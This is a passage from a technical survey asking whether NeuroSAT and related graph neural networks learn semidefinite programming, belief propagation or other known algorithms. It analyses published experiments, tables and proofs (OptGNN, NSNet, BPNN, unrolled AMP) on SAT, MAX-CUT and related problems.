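Even so, an SDP solver that used too few dimensions could also get stuck. The guarantee against this does not cover the larger Latin squares and Sudoku, because Hůla and colleagues' embeddings have only 16 dimensions. SR(40) is a better test in this respect, since 16 dimensions are more than enough for 40 variables. One start still missed hundreds of satisfiable SR(40) formulas that some other start solved. This suggests a non-convex objective, although the guarantee concerns two-literal clauses, and two sets of equally good SDP vectors can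 round to assignments of different quality.

Many kinds of solver depend on their starting point, including local search and gradient descent on the independent-rounding loss. However, some formulas are apparently hard for this network from nearly any start. If every start had an independent 80% chance of solving any given SR(40) formula, 32 starts would solve practically all 5,000, but 543 remained unsolved. Comparing these formulas with those that other solvers fail on would help identify the algorithm, but the totals in the table are not enough to do this.

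### What the curriculum owes to the SDP idea

Hůla and colleagues also used the comparison with SDP to design a faster training procedure. They had noticed that an SDP solver needs a stricter convergence threshold, and therefore more steps, on harder versions of MaxSAT. By analogy, a network should first learn on small formulas with few rounds and then move on to larger formulas with more rounds.

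The curriculum starts with formulas of five variables. It adds two variables when the network reaches a target accuracy or after 200 passes through the training data at the current size. The target rises from 65% for the smallest formulas to 85% for those with 40 variables. At each size, the training set also includes formulas from the four previous sizes, which makes training more stable.

On the same graphics processor, the public implementation of the original NeuroSAT took 5 hours and 23 minutes to reach 85% accuracy. The simplified network took 3 hours and 44 minutes without the curriculum and 34 minutes with it. The total speed-up is about 9.5 times, slightly less than the "more than an order of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. The curriculum accounts for a factor of about 6.6. The simplified network accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which may include the effect of a changed learning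 rate.

Most of the gain thus comes from the curriculum, but this doesn't show that the SDP account is right, because any iterative solver that needs more steps on larger formulas could benefit from the same schedule. Hůla and colleagues mention a similar result for regression problems, which transformers learned to fit much faster when the number of dimensions increased gradually during training.

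Later results suggest that the curriculum mainly compensates for a weak training signal. A SAT/UNSAT label provides one bit about a whole formula, and early in training the network is unlikely to connect that bit to an assignment of 40 variables. Mojžíšek and colleagues needed the curriculum only for networks trained on these labels, not for those trained on known solutions or on the clause probabilities, even though those networks also improve their assignments over many rounds. The 2024 network trained on the independent-rounding loss also began to improve quickly on 40-variable formulas without training on any smaller ones. If the curriculum worked because the network was learning an SDP solver's gradual convergence, it should presumably have helped these networks too.

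## Does the network behave like belief propagation?

Hůla and colleagues also compare NeuroSAT with belief propagation (BP). Both pass messages between a formula's clauses and its literals or variables, and decimation, a technique from the BP literature, helps NeuroSAT solve more formulas. However, BP estimates marginals, which describe all the solutions of a formula together, whereas NeuroSAT's literals tend to settle on one solution.

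### What the architecture already guarantees

NeuroSAT and survey propagation both alternate between sending messages to the clauses and sending messages back from them. NeuroSAT's messages are vectors, and Hůla and colleagues note that survey propagation's messages are also vectors, with one component each for true, false and undecided.

These features come from the design that Selsam and colleagues chose, and a copy of NeuroSAT with random weights has them too. We therefore can't use them to identify which algorithm training produced.

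NeuroSAT's architecture also differs from BP in that each literal has a single embedding and sends the same message to all its clauses, whereas a BP variable sends a separate message to each.

### Decimation with the network

Decimation needs a measure of how sure the solver is about each variable. Hůla and colleagues used the distances from a literal's embedding to the average "true" and "false" vectors, and suggested treating these as marginal probabilities. Their procedure was:

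1. Run the network on the formula from 16 random starts.
2. If this doesn't solve the formula, fix every variable whose embedding lies within 1.9 of one of the average vectors. They chose this threshold by looking at a histogram of the distances.
3. Simplify the formula and run the network again, with one start for each simplified formula.

The two passes together use at most 32 starts, so the natural comparison is with 32 starts on the original formula:

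| Satisfiable formulas | Number | Solved with 32 starts | Solved with 16 starts, then decimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR(40) | 5,000 | 4,457 (89.1%) | 4,716 (94%) |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 200 | 192 (96%) | 200 (100%) |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 200 | 197 (98.5%) | 197 (98.5%) |
| Logical circuits | 344 | 319 (92.7%) | 319 (92.7%) |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 200 | 94 (47%) | 103 (51.5%) |

On SR(40), the first 16 starts left 558 formulas unsolved, and the second pass solved 274 of them. Without decimation, doubling the starts from 16 to 32 solved only 15 more. Extra runs therefore helped far more on simplified formulas than on the originals. On the circuits, neither method solved any of the 25 formulas that the first 16 starts had missed.

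Some of the published counts are inconsistent. The supplement lists 4 more 9×9 Latin squares as solved in a third pass, which brings the total to 204 out of 200. It also lists 83 Sudoku puzzles for the first pass where the main table has 92, though the 46% printed next to the 83 fits 92. An error of a few formulas could matter for the larger Latin squares and Sudoku, where decimation leads by eight and nine, but would hardly matter for SR(40), where it leads by 259.

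### What decimation requires of a solver

Decimation can work without marginals. The procedure above requires only that a literal close to one of the average vectors is likely to have the right value, and it never turns the distances into probabilities. Many solvers could supply a similar confidence measure. One could fix the variables whose vectors lie closest to the truth vector or its opposite in a semidefinite solver, or those that keep the same value across several good assignments in a local search. If decimation also improved these solvers, its success with the network would not favour BP over them.

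Part of the gain may not depend on the distances, because fixing variables makes a formula smaller and NeuroSAT solves small formulas more easily. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen variables to the values the network prefers would test this, but Hůla and colleagues report no such control.

The way they fixed variables also works rather poorly with marginals. Suppose a formula has ten variables and each solution makes exactly one of them false. Each variable is true in nine of the ten solutions, so all the marginals are 0.9. Fixing all ten variables to true at once leaves no solution, but fixing them one at a time works because a new run after each step takes the earlier choices into account.

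This is why researchers who use BP fix few variables per run. Skenderi and colleagues fixed one node at a time in their graph-colouring experiments, and report that BP found far fewer solutions when they fixed a constant fraction of the nodes at each step. The network's version fixed every variable under the threshold at once and still did well on SR(40). That would make sense if the confident values belonged to a single solution that the network had partly assembled. If they were marginals, we would expect more conflicts between them, so the experiment slightly favours the partial-solution reading.

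### NeuroSAT and belief propagation on the same formulas

Hůla and colleagues also ran BP itself on their test formulas, once per formula and for at most 1,000 iterations, without decimation. The NeuroSAT figures below come from a single start, also without decimation:

| Satisfiable formulas | NeuroSAT | BP |
|---|---|---|
| SR(40) | 80.0% | 42.34% |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 56.5% | 32.5% |
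| Logical circuits | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 17.5% | 6% |

NeuroSAT doesn't simply run BP and read off the likelier value of each variable. If it did, the two columns should be similar, but at least 37% of the SR(40) formulas are ones that NeuroSAT solves and BP doesn't.

The circuit result, which looks the most striking, may reflect rounding more than BP's estimates. Rounding can fail even with exact marginals, as it did for the earlier formula that requires exactly one of two variables to be true. Formulas that encode arithmetic often have many solutions and contain many similar gates, which output true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If both inputs are free, the marginals of the inputs and the output are all 1/2.

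A stronger comparison would include versions of BP that commit to a single assignment. Decimation is one way to do that. Another is reinforcement, which Skenderi and colleagues tested on graph colouring. Each variable multiplies its outgoing messages by a power of its own current estimate. In the notation used earlier for formulas, the update becomes

$$\mu_{i\to a}(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)^{\,r_t}\prod_{b\in V(i)\setminus a}\mu_{b\to i}(x_i)$$

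The exponent $r_t$ starts at 0, which gives ordinary BP, and rises gradually towards 1. This strengthens each variable's current bias until nearly all the estimates are close to 0 or 1. A single run therefore ends with an assignment, as a successful NeuroSAT run does. Reinforcement did worse than the other colouring algorithms in the benchmark, although it had less running time.

Unsatisfiable formulas need a different modification, because they have no solutions and so no marginals. One can soften the clauses by multiplying an assignment's weight by $e^{-\beta}$ for each clause it violates, instead of by zero. The clause message $1-\delta_{a\to i}$ then becomes $1-(1-e^{-\beta})\,\delta_{a\to i}$, and marginals exist for every formula. Skenderi and colleagues start from equations of this form for colouring, then take the limit of large $\beta$. Half of NeuroSAT's training formulas are unsatisfiable,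 so softened BP is a more natural candidate than standard BP. The published table doesn't rule out softened or reinforced BP.

The totals also don't show whether NeuroSAT and BP fail on the same formulas. On SR(40), the share of formulas that both solve could be anywhere from about 22% to 42%. At the upper end, NeuroSAT would solve every formula that BP solves. Even this would be weak evidence of a shared method, since the same formulas might be easy for any solver. One would have to show that the network agrees with BP more closely than with, say, a local search.

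### One solution or all of them

On solved formulas, each literal's vector lies close to the average vector for its own truth value and far from the average for the other value. If these distances represented marginals, the vectors for a variable that is true in half of the solutions should lie about midway between the two averages.

Extreme distances would still be compatible with marginals if the variables in the test formulas hardly varied between solutions. This is true of some variables in SR($n$). Because of how the generator builds its pairs, all solutions of a satisfiable formula agree on the variables in its last clause, so the marginals of those variables are 0 or 1.

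But other variables are often free, since the network found different solutions from different random starts for a large share of satisfiable formulas. A variable that differs between two solutions has a marginal strictly between 0 and 1. In one run, its literals end up near the averages for one truth value, and in another run near those for the other. The final distances therefore depend on which solution the run reached, so they can't be marginals over all solutions, which are the same for every start.

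We can't use the Latin squares and Sudoku puzzles to tell whether the network estimates marginals or searches for an assignment. Each has exactly one solution, so the exact marginals are identical to that solution, and both kinds of network would look the same.

The network could still use something like marginals in the early rounds, before the literals separate. Marginals could also appear across runs, because if the network reached each solution about equally often, the share of successful runs in which a variable ends up true would approximate its marginal. NeuroSAT would then roughly sample solutions, which is a different procedure from BP.

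*Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) reports a different quantity, called support, in the literal embeddings of NeuroSAT and three modified versions. In the usual sense, a literal supports a clause if it is the only true literal in that clause. Support is related to the warnings in survey propagation, but it is just as useful in local search because it determines how many satisfied clauses would become unsatisfied if the variable flipped. Finding it in the embeddings therefore does not favour a message-passing algorithm over local search.

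### Networks trained to output marginals

One can also train a network directly on marginals. According to *NSNet*, the pioneering work is *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (2018), in which Yoon, Liao and colleagues used graph neural networks to estimate marginals in relatively small probability models with binary variables. Such a network and BP both estimate marginals, so close agreement between their outputs would be unsurprising. That agreement would not show that the network takes BP's steps, or that a network trained on SAT/UNSAT labels estimates marginals.

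*NSNet* includes an experiment of this kind, which trained one copy of NeuroSAT's architecture on exact marginals, computed by a solver that listed every solution, and another on a single known solution per formula. The experiment then rounded the outputs of both networks and BP to assignments after 10 iterations. The table shows the percentage of satisfiable formulas solved. The variables in the "community" formulas fall into loosely connected groups, to imitate industrial problems.

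| Formulas | BP | NeuroSAT, trained on marginals | NeuroSAT, trained on one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR, 10–40 variables | 49.7% | 47.8% | 44.2% |
| Random 3-SAT, 10–40 variables | 51.4% | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| Community, 10–40 variables | 36.5% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| SR, 40–200 variables | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Random 3-SAT, 40–200 variables | 7.2% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Community, 40–200 variables | 6.6% | 5.6% | 1.6% |

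The network trained on marginals does much better than BP on small community formulas, but solves only a third as many large SR formulas as BP does. These differences make it less likely that the network learned BP, as its results on small SR and 3-SAT formulas might suggest, where it solves nearly as many as BP.

BP and the network also respond differently to more iterations. Averaged over all the test sets, BP improved from 26.2% of formulas solved at 10 iterations to 34.3% at 100, then fell to 21.3% at 500, probably because its estimates oscillated. The network had its best result, 35.2%, at 500. So even a network trained on the quantity that BP estimates doesn't reproduce BP's behaviour. However, these percentages don't measure how far either set of estimates was from the exact marginals.

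In the earlier comparison on SR(40), BP could run for up to 1,000 iterations. Since its performance declines after 100, its 42.34% may not be the best that plain BP can do on those formulas.

Training on one known solution per formula also pushes a network towards marginals, though less directly. Suppose a variable is true in a fraction $m$ of the solutions, and the training procedure picks a solution at random. If the network predicts "true" with probability $p$, its expected cross-entropy loss is

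$$-m\log p-(1-m)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=m$, the exact marginal. An actual solver doesn't pick solutions uniformly, so the network learns a distorted marginal instead. In both cases, the best prediction is an average over solutions.

Hedging is a poor way to find a single consistent assignment, and the results are consistent with this. Skenderi and colleagues found that a copy of NeuroSAT trained on known solutions did far worse than one trained on the clause-probability loss from the previous section, which needs no solutions. Mojžíšek and colleagues instead used the solution closest to the network's current state as the target, which helped considerably on problems with many solutions. SAT/UNSAT labels don't reward this hedging, so there is less reason to expect marginals from the original NeuroSAT.

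### Behaviour on large random problems

Large random formulas offer another comparison, because physicists have studied where message-passing algorithms stop working on them. The estimates by Skenderi and colleagues of where each solver fails on very large formulas, in clauses per variable, cover four literals per clause as well as three:

| | Three literals | Four literals |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions break up into clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 |
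| NeuroSAT fails | 3.8 | about 8.1 or lower |
| Survey propagation with decimation fails | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Local search fails | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Formulas become unsatisfiable | 4.27 | 9.93 |

With three literals, NeuroSAT's limit of 3.8 is close to the point where clusters appear and to the limit of about 3.9 that Maneva and colleagues report for BP with decimation. But with four literals, NeuroSAT fails well before clusters appear, so they can't be the general explanation. The similar limits for three literals therefore don't establish that NeuroSAT fails for the same reason as BP. The benchmark did not run BP on these formulas, so there is no direct comparison for four literals.

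For graph colouring, the benchmark does include BP. With five colours, BP with decimation still works on large graphs with an average of 12.4 neighbours per node, while a graph neural network fails at 11.4 or earlier. But that network adjusts its weights anew for every graph, so it has no fixed trained procedure to compare with BP.

The effect of size is more revealing, because survey propagation improves on larger formulas while NeuroSAT gets worse. Survey propagation does poorly on formulas with up to 256 variables, where short loops often stop it from converging. Larger formulas have longer loops. With three literals per clause, NeuroSAT solved 84.5% of the satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables and 71.1% of those with 512 or 1,024. With four literals, its score fell from 47.5% to 15.3%. Some of this decline must come from training only on formulas with up to 256 variables, but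 we would expect a faithful copy of survey propagation to improve.

NeuroSAT also fails differently from message-passing algorithms, which Skenderi and colleagues say return a mostly random configuration once they stop working. A random assignment violates 12.5% of three-literal clauses on average. On the formulas it failed to solve, NeuroSAT violated an average of 0.72% of clauses, close to the 0.61% for local search. Its failed assignments are almost good enough, as an optimiser's would be. This version of NeuroSAT learned from a loss that rewards such assignments, so the result alone is weak evidence about the original. But networks trained on SAT/UNSAT labels also leave few clauses unsatisfied on formulas that have no solution.

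### Comparing distances with marginals directly

There appears to be no published study that compares NeuroSAT's distances with marginals variable by variable. It would be feasible, since the *NSNet* experiments used exact marginals for 50,000 formulas of each type, with 10 to 40 variables. For each variable, let $d_T$ and $d_F$ be the distances from the embedding of its positive literal to the average "true" and "false" vectors. A simple score is

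$$s_i=\frac{d_F-d_T}{d_F+d_T}$$

which is 1 at the "true" average and $-1$ at the "false" one. One could compute this after every round and compare it with $2p_i-1$, using both the exact marginals and BP's estimates for $p_i$.

For survey propagation, the corresponding quantity is the difference between the probabilities that the clauses force the variable to be true and to be false. Skenderi and colleagues give these as

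$$S_i^{\pm}=\frac{\pi_i^{\pm}(1-\pi_i^{\mp})}{1-\pi_i^{+}\pi_i^{-}},\qquad \pi_i^{\pm}=1-\prod_{b\in V_\pm(i)}(1-\eta_{b\to i})$$

where $V_+(i)$ and $V_-(i)$ are the clauses that contain $x_i$ and $\neg x_i$. The score to compare with $s_i$ is then $S_i^+-S_i^-$.

A high correlation with the exact marginals would not be enough to show that the network behaves like BP, because frozen variables alone could produce it. Their marginals are 0 or 1, and any good solver gives them the right value. The test should leave these variables out, or at least report them separately. It should also compare the network's errors with BP's. On the three-clause formula from the first section, for example, BP gives $x_2$ a probability of about 0.92 when the exact marginal is 1. The network's scores would first need to be converted to probabilities, using a separate set of formulas. If they then deviated from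 the exact marginals on the same variables and in the same direction as BP's, that would be much harder to explain by a different algorithm.

Survey propagation often fails to converge on formulas small enough to enumerate, so testing for it would require a separate set of formulas with several hundred variables or more, and a network trained on formulas of that size. Exact marginals may be infeasible to compute for these formulas, but one could still test whether the network's scores track survey propagation more closely than they track BP.

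## Can a graph neural network run these algorithms, and does training find them?

The comparisons so far started from a trained network and looked for an algorithm inside it. Other researchers start from semidefinite programming (SDP) or belief propagation (BP), build a graph neural network that can run it, and then train that network. Mojžíšek and colleagues cite such work as showing that message passing can optimise SDP relaxations by gradient steps. However, a proof that suitable weights exist shows only that the network can run the algorithm, and training may arrive at quite different weights.

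### A network that can solve semidefinite programs

*Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents OptGNN, a network for finding assignments that satisfy as many constraints as possible, as in MaxSAT and the maximum cut problem (MAX-CUT).

For MAX-CUT, the relaxation gives each node $i$ a unit vector $\mathbf v_i$ and rewards neighbours for pointing in opposite directions. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ therefore subtracts the neighbours' vectors and rescales the result to length 1:

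$$\mathbf v_i\leftarrow\mathbf v_i-\eta\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf v_j$$

Layer $t$ of OptGNN collects the same two ingredients but combines them with a trained matrix $M_t$, again followed by rescaling:

$$\mathbf v_i\leftarrow M_t\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf v_i\\ \sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf v_j\end{bmatrix}$$

If $M_t=[\,I\;\;{-\eta I}\,]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the layer performs exactly a gradient step. With any other matrix, it computes a different update from the same information.

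Longer clauses, which the MAX-2-SAT relaxation doesn't cover, need extra vectors for groups of variables. These vectors have to satisfy more conditions than unit length, so rescaling is not enough. OptGNN instead uses a loss that penalises violations:

$$\mathcal L_\rho(\mathbf v)=\mathcal L_o(\mathbf v)+\rho\,\mathcal L_c(\mathbf v)^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_o$ is the SDP objective, signed so that lower is better. $\mathcal L_c$ measures how far the vectors violate the conditions, and $\rho$ sets the weight of this penalty. Each layer multiplies $M_t$ by the current vectors stacked on the gradient of this loss. As in the two-literal case, message passing can compute the gradient.

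The main theorem covers problems with $|P|$ constraints, each on $k$ variables that can take $q$ values. It guarantees that gradient descent on a loss of this form gets within $\epsilon$ of the SDP optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$, in a number of steps polynomial in $|P|q^k$, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The descent adds a little random noise when it slows down, which lets it escape saddle points. Since the right matrices turn each layer into one such step, some setting of OptGNN's weights solves the SDP.

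OptGNN can solve this SDP whether or not the unique games conjecture is true. Only the word "optimal" in the paper's title depends on the conjecture, which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case approximation ratio for these problems than the SDP provides. If the conjecture is false, a better algorithm might exist.

The theorem also requires embeddings with $|P|q^k$ dimensions, which is $430\times2^3=3{,}440$ for a formula with 430 three-literal clauses. NeuroSAT's embeddings have 128. NeuroSAT also has no nodes for groups of variables, and its design doesn't supply the gradient of an SDP loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

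For clauses with two literals, though, NeuroSAT's own graph would probably be enough. Suppose each clause sends back the sum of its literals' vectors, and each literal subtracts that sum from the truth vector $\mathbf y_0$. The literal $x_i$ then gets $\mathbf y_0-\mathbf y_i-\mathbf y_j$ from the clause $x_i\lor x_j$. The SDP gradient is proportional to $\mathbf y_0-\mathbf y_j$, so the only error is the extra $-\mathbf y_i$. If the step size is small, this term shortens $\mathbf y_i$ before rescaling, which has the same effect as a slightly larger step. The double counting that spoils BP is therefore harmless here. Flip, the operation that gives each literal the embedding of its negation, would let the two literals of a variable share what they received, though this might take an extra round. This is only a sketch of a capacity result, since it ignores how accurately NeuroSAT's LSTMs could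 do the arithmetic.

### What OptGNN does after training

Yau and colleagues train OptGNN to minimise the SDP loss, averaged over many problems, without labels or known solutions. To get an assignment, they round the final vectors with several random hyperplanes and keep the best result.

On random graphs with 400 to 500 nodes, OptGNN took about a quarter of a second to find cuts that were on average 99.4% as large as those that Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, found in one second. On standard benchmark graphs with 800 nodes, OptGNN's cuts fell short of the best known values by 109 on average, compared with 245 for the Goemans–Williamson algorithm and 1.2 for the best neural method, ANYCSP.

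OptGNN beat the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, but a network that solved the same SDP and rounded the result should only have matched it. OptGNN may have done better by keeping the best of several roundings. Or training may have led it to depart from the algorithm and produce vectors that score worse on the SDP objective but round to better solutions.

The results on Max-3-SAT point the same way. Yau and colleagues trained OptGNN on random formulas with 100 variables and compared it with plain gradient descent on the same loss. They also ran WalkSAT, a classical local search. The table shows the average number of unsatisfied clauses:

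| Method | 400 clauses | 415 clauses | 430 clauses | Seconds per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the loss | 6.85 | 7.52 | 8.32 | about 6.8 |
| OptGNN | 4.46 | 5.15 | 5.84 | 0.01 |
| WalkSAT, 1 restart | 0.94 | 1.46 | 1.97 | 0.01 |
| WalkSAT, 100 restarts | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12–0.40 |

All these methods do far better than a random assignment, which would leave 50 to 54 clauses unsatisfied. But the trained network leaves about a third fewer clauses unsatisfied than gradient descent and takes a tiny fraction of the time. We would expect no such advantage if training had produced $M_t=[\,I\;\;{-\eta I}\,]$. Hůla and colleagues also found that a network trained with their independent-rounding loss beat direct descent. In both cases, the network could have implemented gradient descent, or something close to it, but training produced a procedure that works better on the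 kind of formula it was trained on.

The paper also includes a learning result, which concerns how much data is needed. With enough training problems, the lowest training loss that any weights achieve is close to the average SDP optimum over the whole distribution of problems. This doesn't establish whether training finds those weights, or whether a network with a low loss reaches it by gradient steps. The number of training problems sufficient for the result grows as $|P|^6q^{6k}$, which is more than $10^{21}$ for 430 three-literal clauses, even before including the terms for accuracy.

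### Bounds from the embeddings

OptGNN's final vectors can also be used to prove that no other solution is much better. The proof uses the dual, a companion problem that every SDP has. Any valid solution to the dual bounds the optimum of the original SDP.

For MAX-CUT, one can write such a bound explicitly. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbouring nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be any numbers at all. Then every cut of a graph with $n$ nodes and $|E|$ edges satisfies

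$$\text{cut}\le\frac{|E|}{2}+\frac14\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i-n\,\lambda_{\min}\Big)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A+\operatorname{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n)$. Bad numbers give a weak bound, though never a false one. At the SDP optimum, each vector points exactly away from the sum of its neighbours' vectors, and the best $\lambda_i$ is the length of that sum. A natural estimate from a network's vectors is therefore $\lambda_i=-\langle\mathbf v_i,\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf v_j\rangle$.

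In a triangle, the best cut contains two of the three edges. At the SDP optimum, the three vectors are at 120 degrees to each other. Each $\lambda_i$ is then 1, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0, and the bound is $1.5+0.75=2.25$. Suppose a network instead finds the best cut and places two vectors at one point and the third opposite. The estimates of $\lambda_i$ are then 0, 0 and 2, $\lambda_{\min}$ is $-1$, and the bound is 2.75. Both bounds prove that no cut contains all three edges, but the SDP solution gives the tighter one.

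Yau and colleagues estimate the dual variables from the embeddings and then correct for the possibility that the estimate is invalid. On random graphs with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, the resulting bounds differed from an SDP solver's by about 20 and took 0.02 seconds to compute, compared with 0.5 seconds for the solver.

As the triangle shows, the tightness of such a bound depends on more than the quality of the cut. A tight bound is therefore better evidence than a good cut that a network has roughly solved the relaxation. But it is evidence only about the final vectors, which the network could reach by steps very different from gradient descent.

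### What an approximation ratio is worth here

For MAX-2-SAT, the 0.878 guarantee is well above the 75% of two-literal clauses that a random assignment satisfies on average. On SR(40) formulas, the same ratio would be worse than the average random assignment. These formulas have about 200 to 230 clauses on average, and a random assignment satisfies about 90% of them, leaving about 21 unsatisfied. A guarantee of 87.8% would allow 24 to 28 unsatisfied clauses even when the formula is satisfiable. Random assignments do better on SR(40) because its clauses are longer. A random assignment fails a clause with $k$ literals with probability $2^{-k}$, and SR clauses have a little over four literals on average.

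An approximation guarantee would have to be far stronger to help with NeuroSAT's task. Telling apart the two formulas in a training pair depends on a single clause, which requires a ratio above about 99.5%. Networks trained on SAT/UNSAT labels often reach that ratio on satisfiable formulas, and no known approximation guarantee explains this.

A random assignment satisfies, on average, seven eighths of clauses with exactly three literals, and Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the optimum unless P = NP. OptGNN satisfied almost 99% of the clauses in the random formulas above. Its theorem can't explain this, because a network could have the optimal worst-case ratio and still do no better than guessing. The result must come from the kind of formula and what the network learned about it.

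Some proofs show only that a graph neural network can run an algorithm with a weak guarantee. Yau and colleagues mention an earlier proof for an algorithm that satisfies at least half as many clauses as the best assignment. A simple randomised algorithm guarantees the same.

### Keeping the fixed points of belief propagation

Kuck and colleagues' belief propagation neural network (BPNN) keeps BP's message rules and learns only the damping.

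Let $m$ be the list of all current messages from clauses to variables, and let $\tilde m$ be the list that BP would compute next. Ordinary damping uses $\tilde m+\alpha(m-\tilde m)$, with a fixed number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The learned version is

$$m_{\text{new}}=\tilde m+H(m-\tilde m)$$

where $H$ is a trained function that looks at all the differences together. It can therefore slow down one message because of what is happening to another.

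A fixed point is a set of messages that an update leaves unchanged. If $m_{\text{new}}=m$, then the difference $d=m-\tilde m$ satisfies $d=H(d)$. If zero is the only solution, then $m=\tilde m$, so the messages are also a fixed point of ordinary BP. The converse also holds, so the two algorithms have exactly the same fixed points. Defining $H$ as $H(x)=x+G(x)-G(0)$, where $G$ is any invertible network, guarantees this for all weights. Then $H(x)=x$ only if $G(x)=G(0)$, which means $x=0$ because $G$ is invertible.

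Training can't destroy this property, so the network keeps much of BP's behavior. On graphs without loops, the network converges and gives the exact partition function, which for a SAT formula is the number of solutions. On some graphs with loops, BP's estimate is provably a lower bound on the partition function, and so is the network's. This guarantee requires, roughly, that variables tend to take the same value. Clauses such as $x_1\lor x_2$ violate that condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover SAT formulas in general.

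The network learns how to reach a fixed point and which one to reach. Kuck and colleagues tested BPNN on Ising models, grids of two-valued variables whose neighbours tend to agree. On 50 grids of 100 variables each, BPNN always converged, while BP failed to converge within 200 iterations on six. BP typically needed 1.7 times as many iterations as BPNN. On the 44 grids where both converged, BPNN's typical error in the logarithm of the partition function was 0.97, compared with 7.20 for BP. BPNN can be more accurate even though it has the same fixed points as BP, because there can be several and the trained network more often found a good one.

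A more flexible version of BPNN adds a trained layer that estimates the partition function from the whole history of the messages. This version doesn't need to converge, but it lacks some of the guarantees. Kuck and colleagues used it to count solutions of SAT formulas. On one family of formulas, its typical error in the logarithm of the count was 0.30, compared with 2.5 for F2, a fast approximate counter. They also tried to train NeuroSAT's architecture to count solutions. It learned nothing useful, though each training set contained at most 73 formulas.

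Kuck and colleagues also tested the effect of double counting messages, which NeuroSAT does because its literals don't exclude a clause's own message when they reply to it. They changed a simplified BPNN to double count in the same way and trained it to estimate partition functions for a model of communities in a network. Its error on new graphs rose from 5.63 to 8.43, slightly worse than the 7.93 of an ordinary graph neural network. Training evidently didn't compensate for the missing exclusion, although the altered BPNN and the ordinary network both still did better than BP, whose error was 11.14.

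### Belief propagation with vectors for messages

*NSNet* changes BP much more. Its network keeps BP's pattern of messages, including the exclusion rule, but replaces each number with a 64-dimensional vector and passes the combined messages through three small trained networks. The result is exactly BP if the vectors have one dimension, two of those networks leave their input unchanged, and the third rescales probabilities to add up to 1. So one possible setting of the architecture's weights gives BP.

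Training pushes the network towards exact marginals but doesn't require it to stay near that setting. After 10 iterations, rounding its estimates solved 63.2% of satisfiable SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, compared with 49.7% for BP. With 40 to 200 variables, it solved 9.1%, compared with 6.0% for BP. Over all test sets, the trained network improved from 35.4% at 10 iterations to 43.0% at 500, while BP first improved and then declined over the same range. A network that had kept BP's fixed points and its way of approaching them would presumably have declined too.

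The network's advantage over BP shrinks when their marginals serve only as starting points for a local search, where BP's rougher estimates are almost as useful. The local search solver Sparrow solved 51.0% of the larger formulas when started from the network's rounded marginals, 49.3% when started from BP's, and 24.8% with its usual random starts.

*NSNet* says that the hidden vectors keep "the same probabilistic interpretation" as BP's messages. This is true for the weights that reproduce BP, but training only requires the final output to match the marginals, so the intermediate vectors need not represent probabilities. The paper itself describes the network's success at counting solutions, where BP failed, as evidence that the network has found a better message-passing algorithm instead of approximating BP. Only BP's wiring and the quantity it estimates demonstrably survive training.

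### When training provably reaches an algorithm

For a few problems, researchers have proved more than capacity. Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*, study compressed sensing, in which one has to recover an unknown signal $x$ from noisy measurements $y=Ax+\text{noise}$. A standard method is approximate message passing (AMP), a relative of BP for problems in which every measurement involves every unknown. It repeats two steps:

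$$x_{\ell+1}=f_\ell\big(A^\top v_\ell+x_\ell\big)$$

$$v_\ell=y-Ax_\ell+\tfrac1c\,v_{\ell-1}\,\langle f'_{\ell-1}\rangle$$

The denoiser $f_\ell$ reduces the noise in each entry of the estimate separately. The vector $v_\ell$ is the part of the measurements that the estimate doesn't yet explain. In the last term, $c$ is the number of measurements per unknown and $\langle f'_{\ell-1}\rangle$ is the average slope of the previous denoiser. This term corrects for feedback from earlier estimates into later ones, much as BP leaves out a clause's own message.

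The best denoiser returns the expected value of a signal entry given its noisy version, so it depends on the signals' distribution. Karan and colleagues replace each denoiser with a small neural network and prove that gradient descent makes it approximately as good as the best one. For signals with very many entries, the whole network's error then approaches that of AMP with the best denoisers.

The proof uses the known fact that, as the number of entries in the signal goes to infinity, each entry that enters an AMP denoiser behaves like the true value plus Gaussian noise. Learning a layer therefore reduces to learning a function of one number from examples, which gradient descent can provably do.

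The assumptions are strong. The matrix $A$ has Gaussian entries, and the signal's entries are independent draws from one distribution, which can't have heavy tails and must be smooth enough once noise is added. Training goes one layer at a time, with fresh examples and a fresh $A$ at each step. Most importantly, the network can't learn any algorithm outside the AMP family, because everything except the denoisers is fixed in advance. When Karan and colleagues trained all layers together in experiments, the network got stuck with worse denoisers. NeuroSAT also learned all its rounds together, from one label at the end.

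Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, fix less of the algorithm. They consider the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the distance from a source to every node of a graph by repeating the update

$$d_v\leftarrow\min_{u}\big(d_u+w_{uv}\big)$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ itself and its neighbours, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between them. After $K$ updates, $d_v$ is the length of the shortest route with at most $K$ edges. The network also takes a minimum over neighbours, but it has to learn what to compute before and after.

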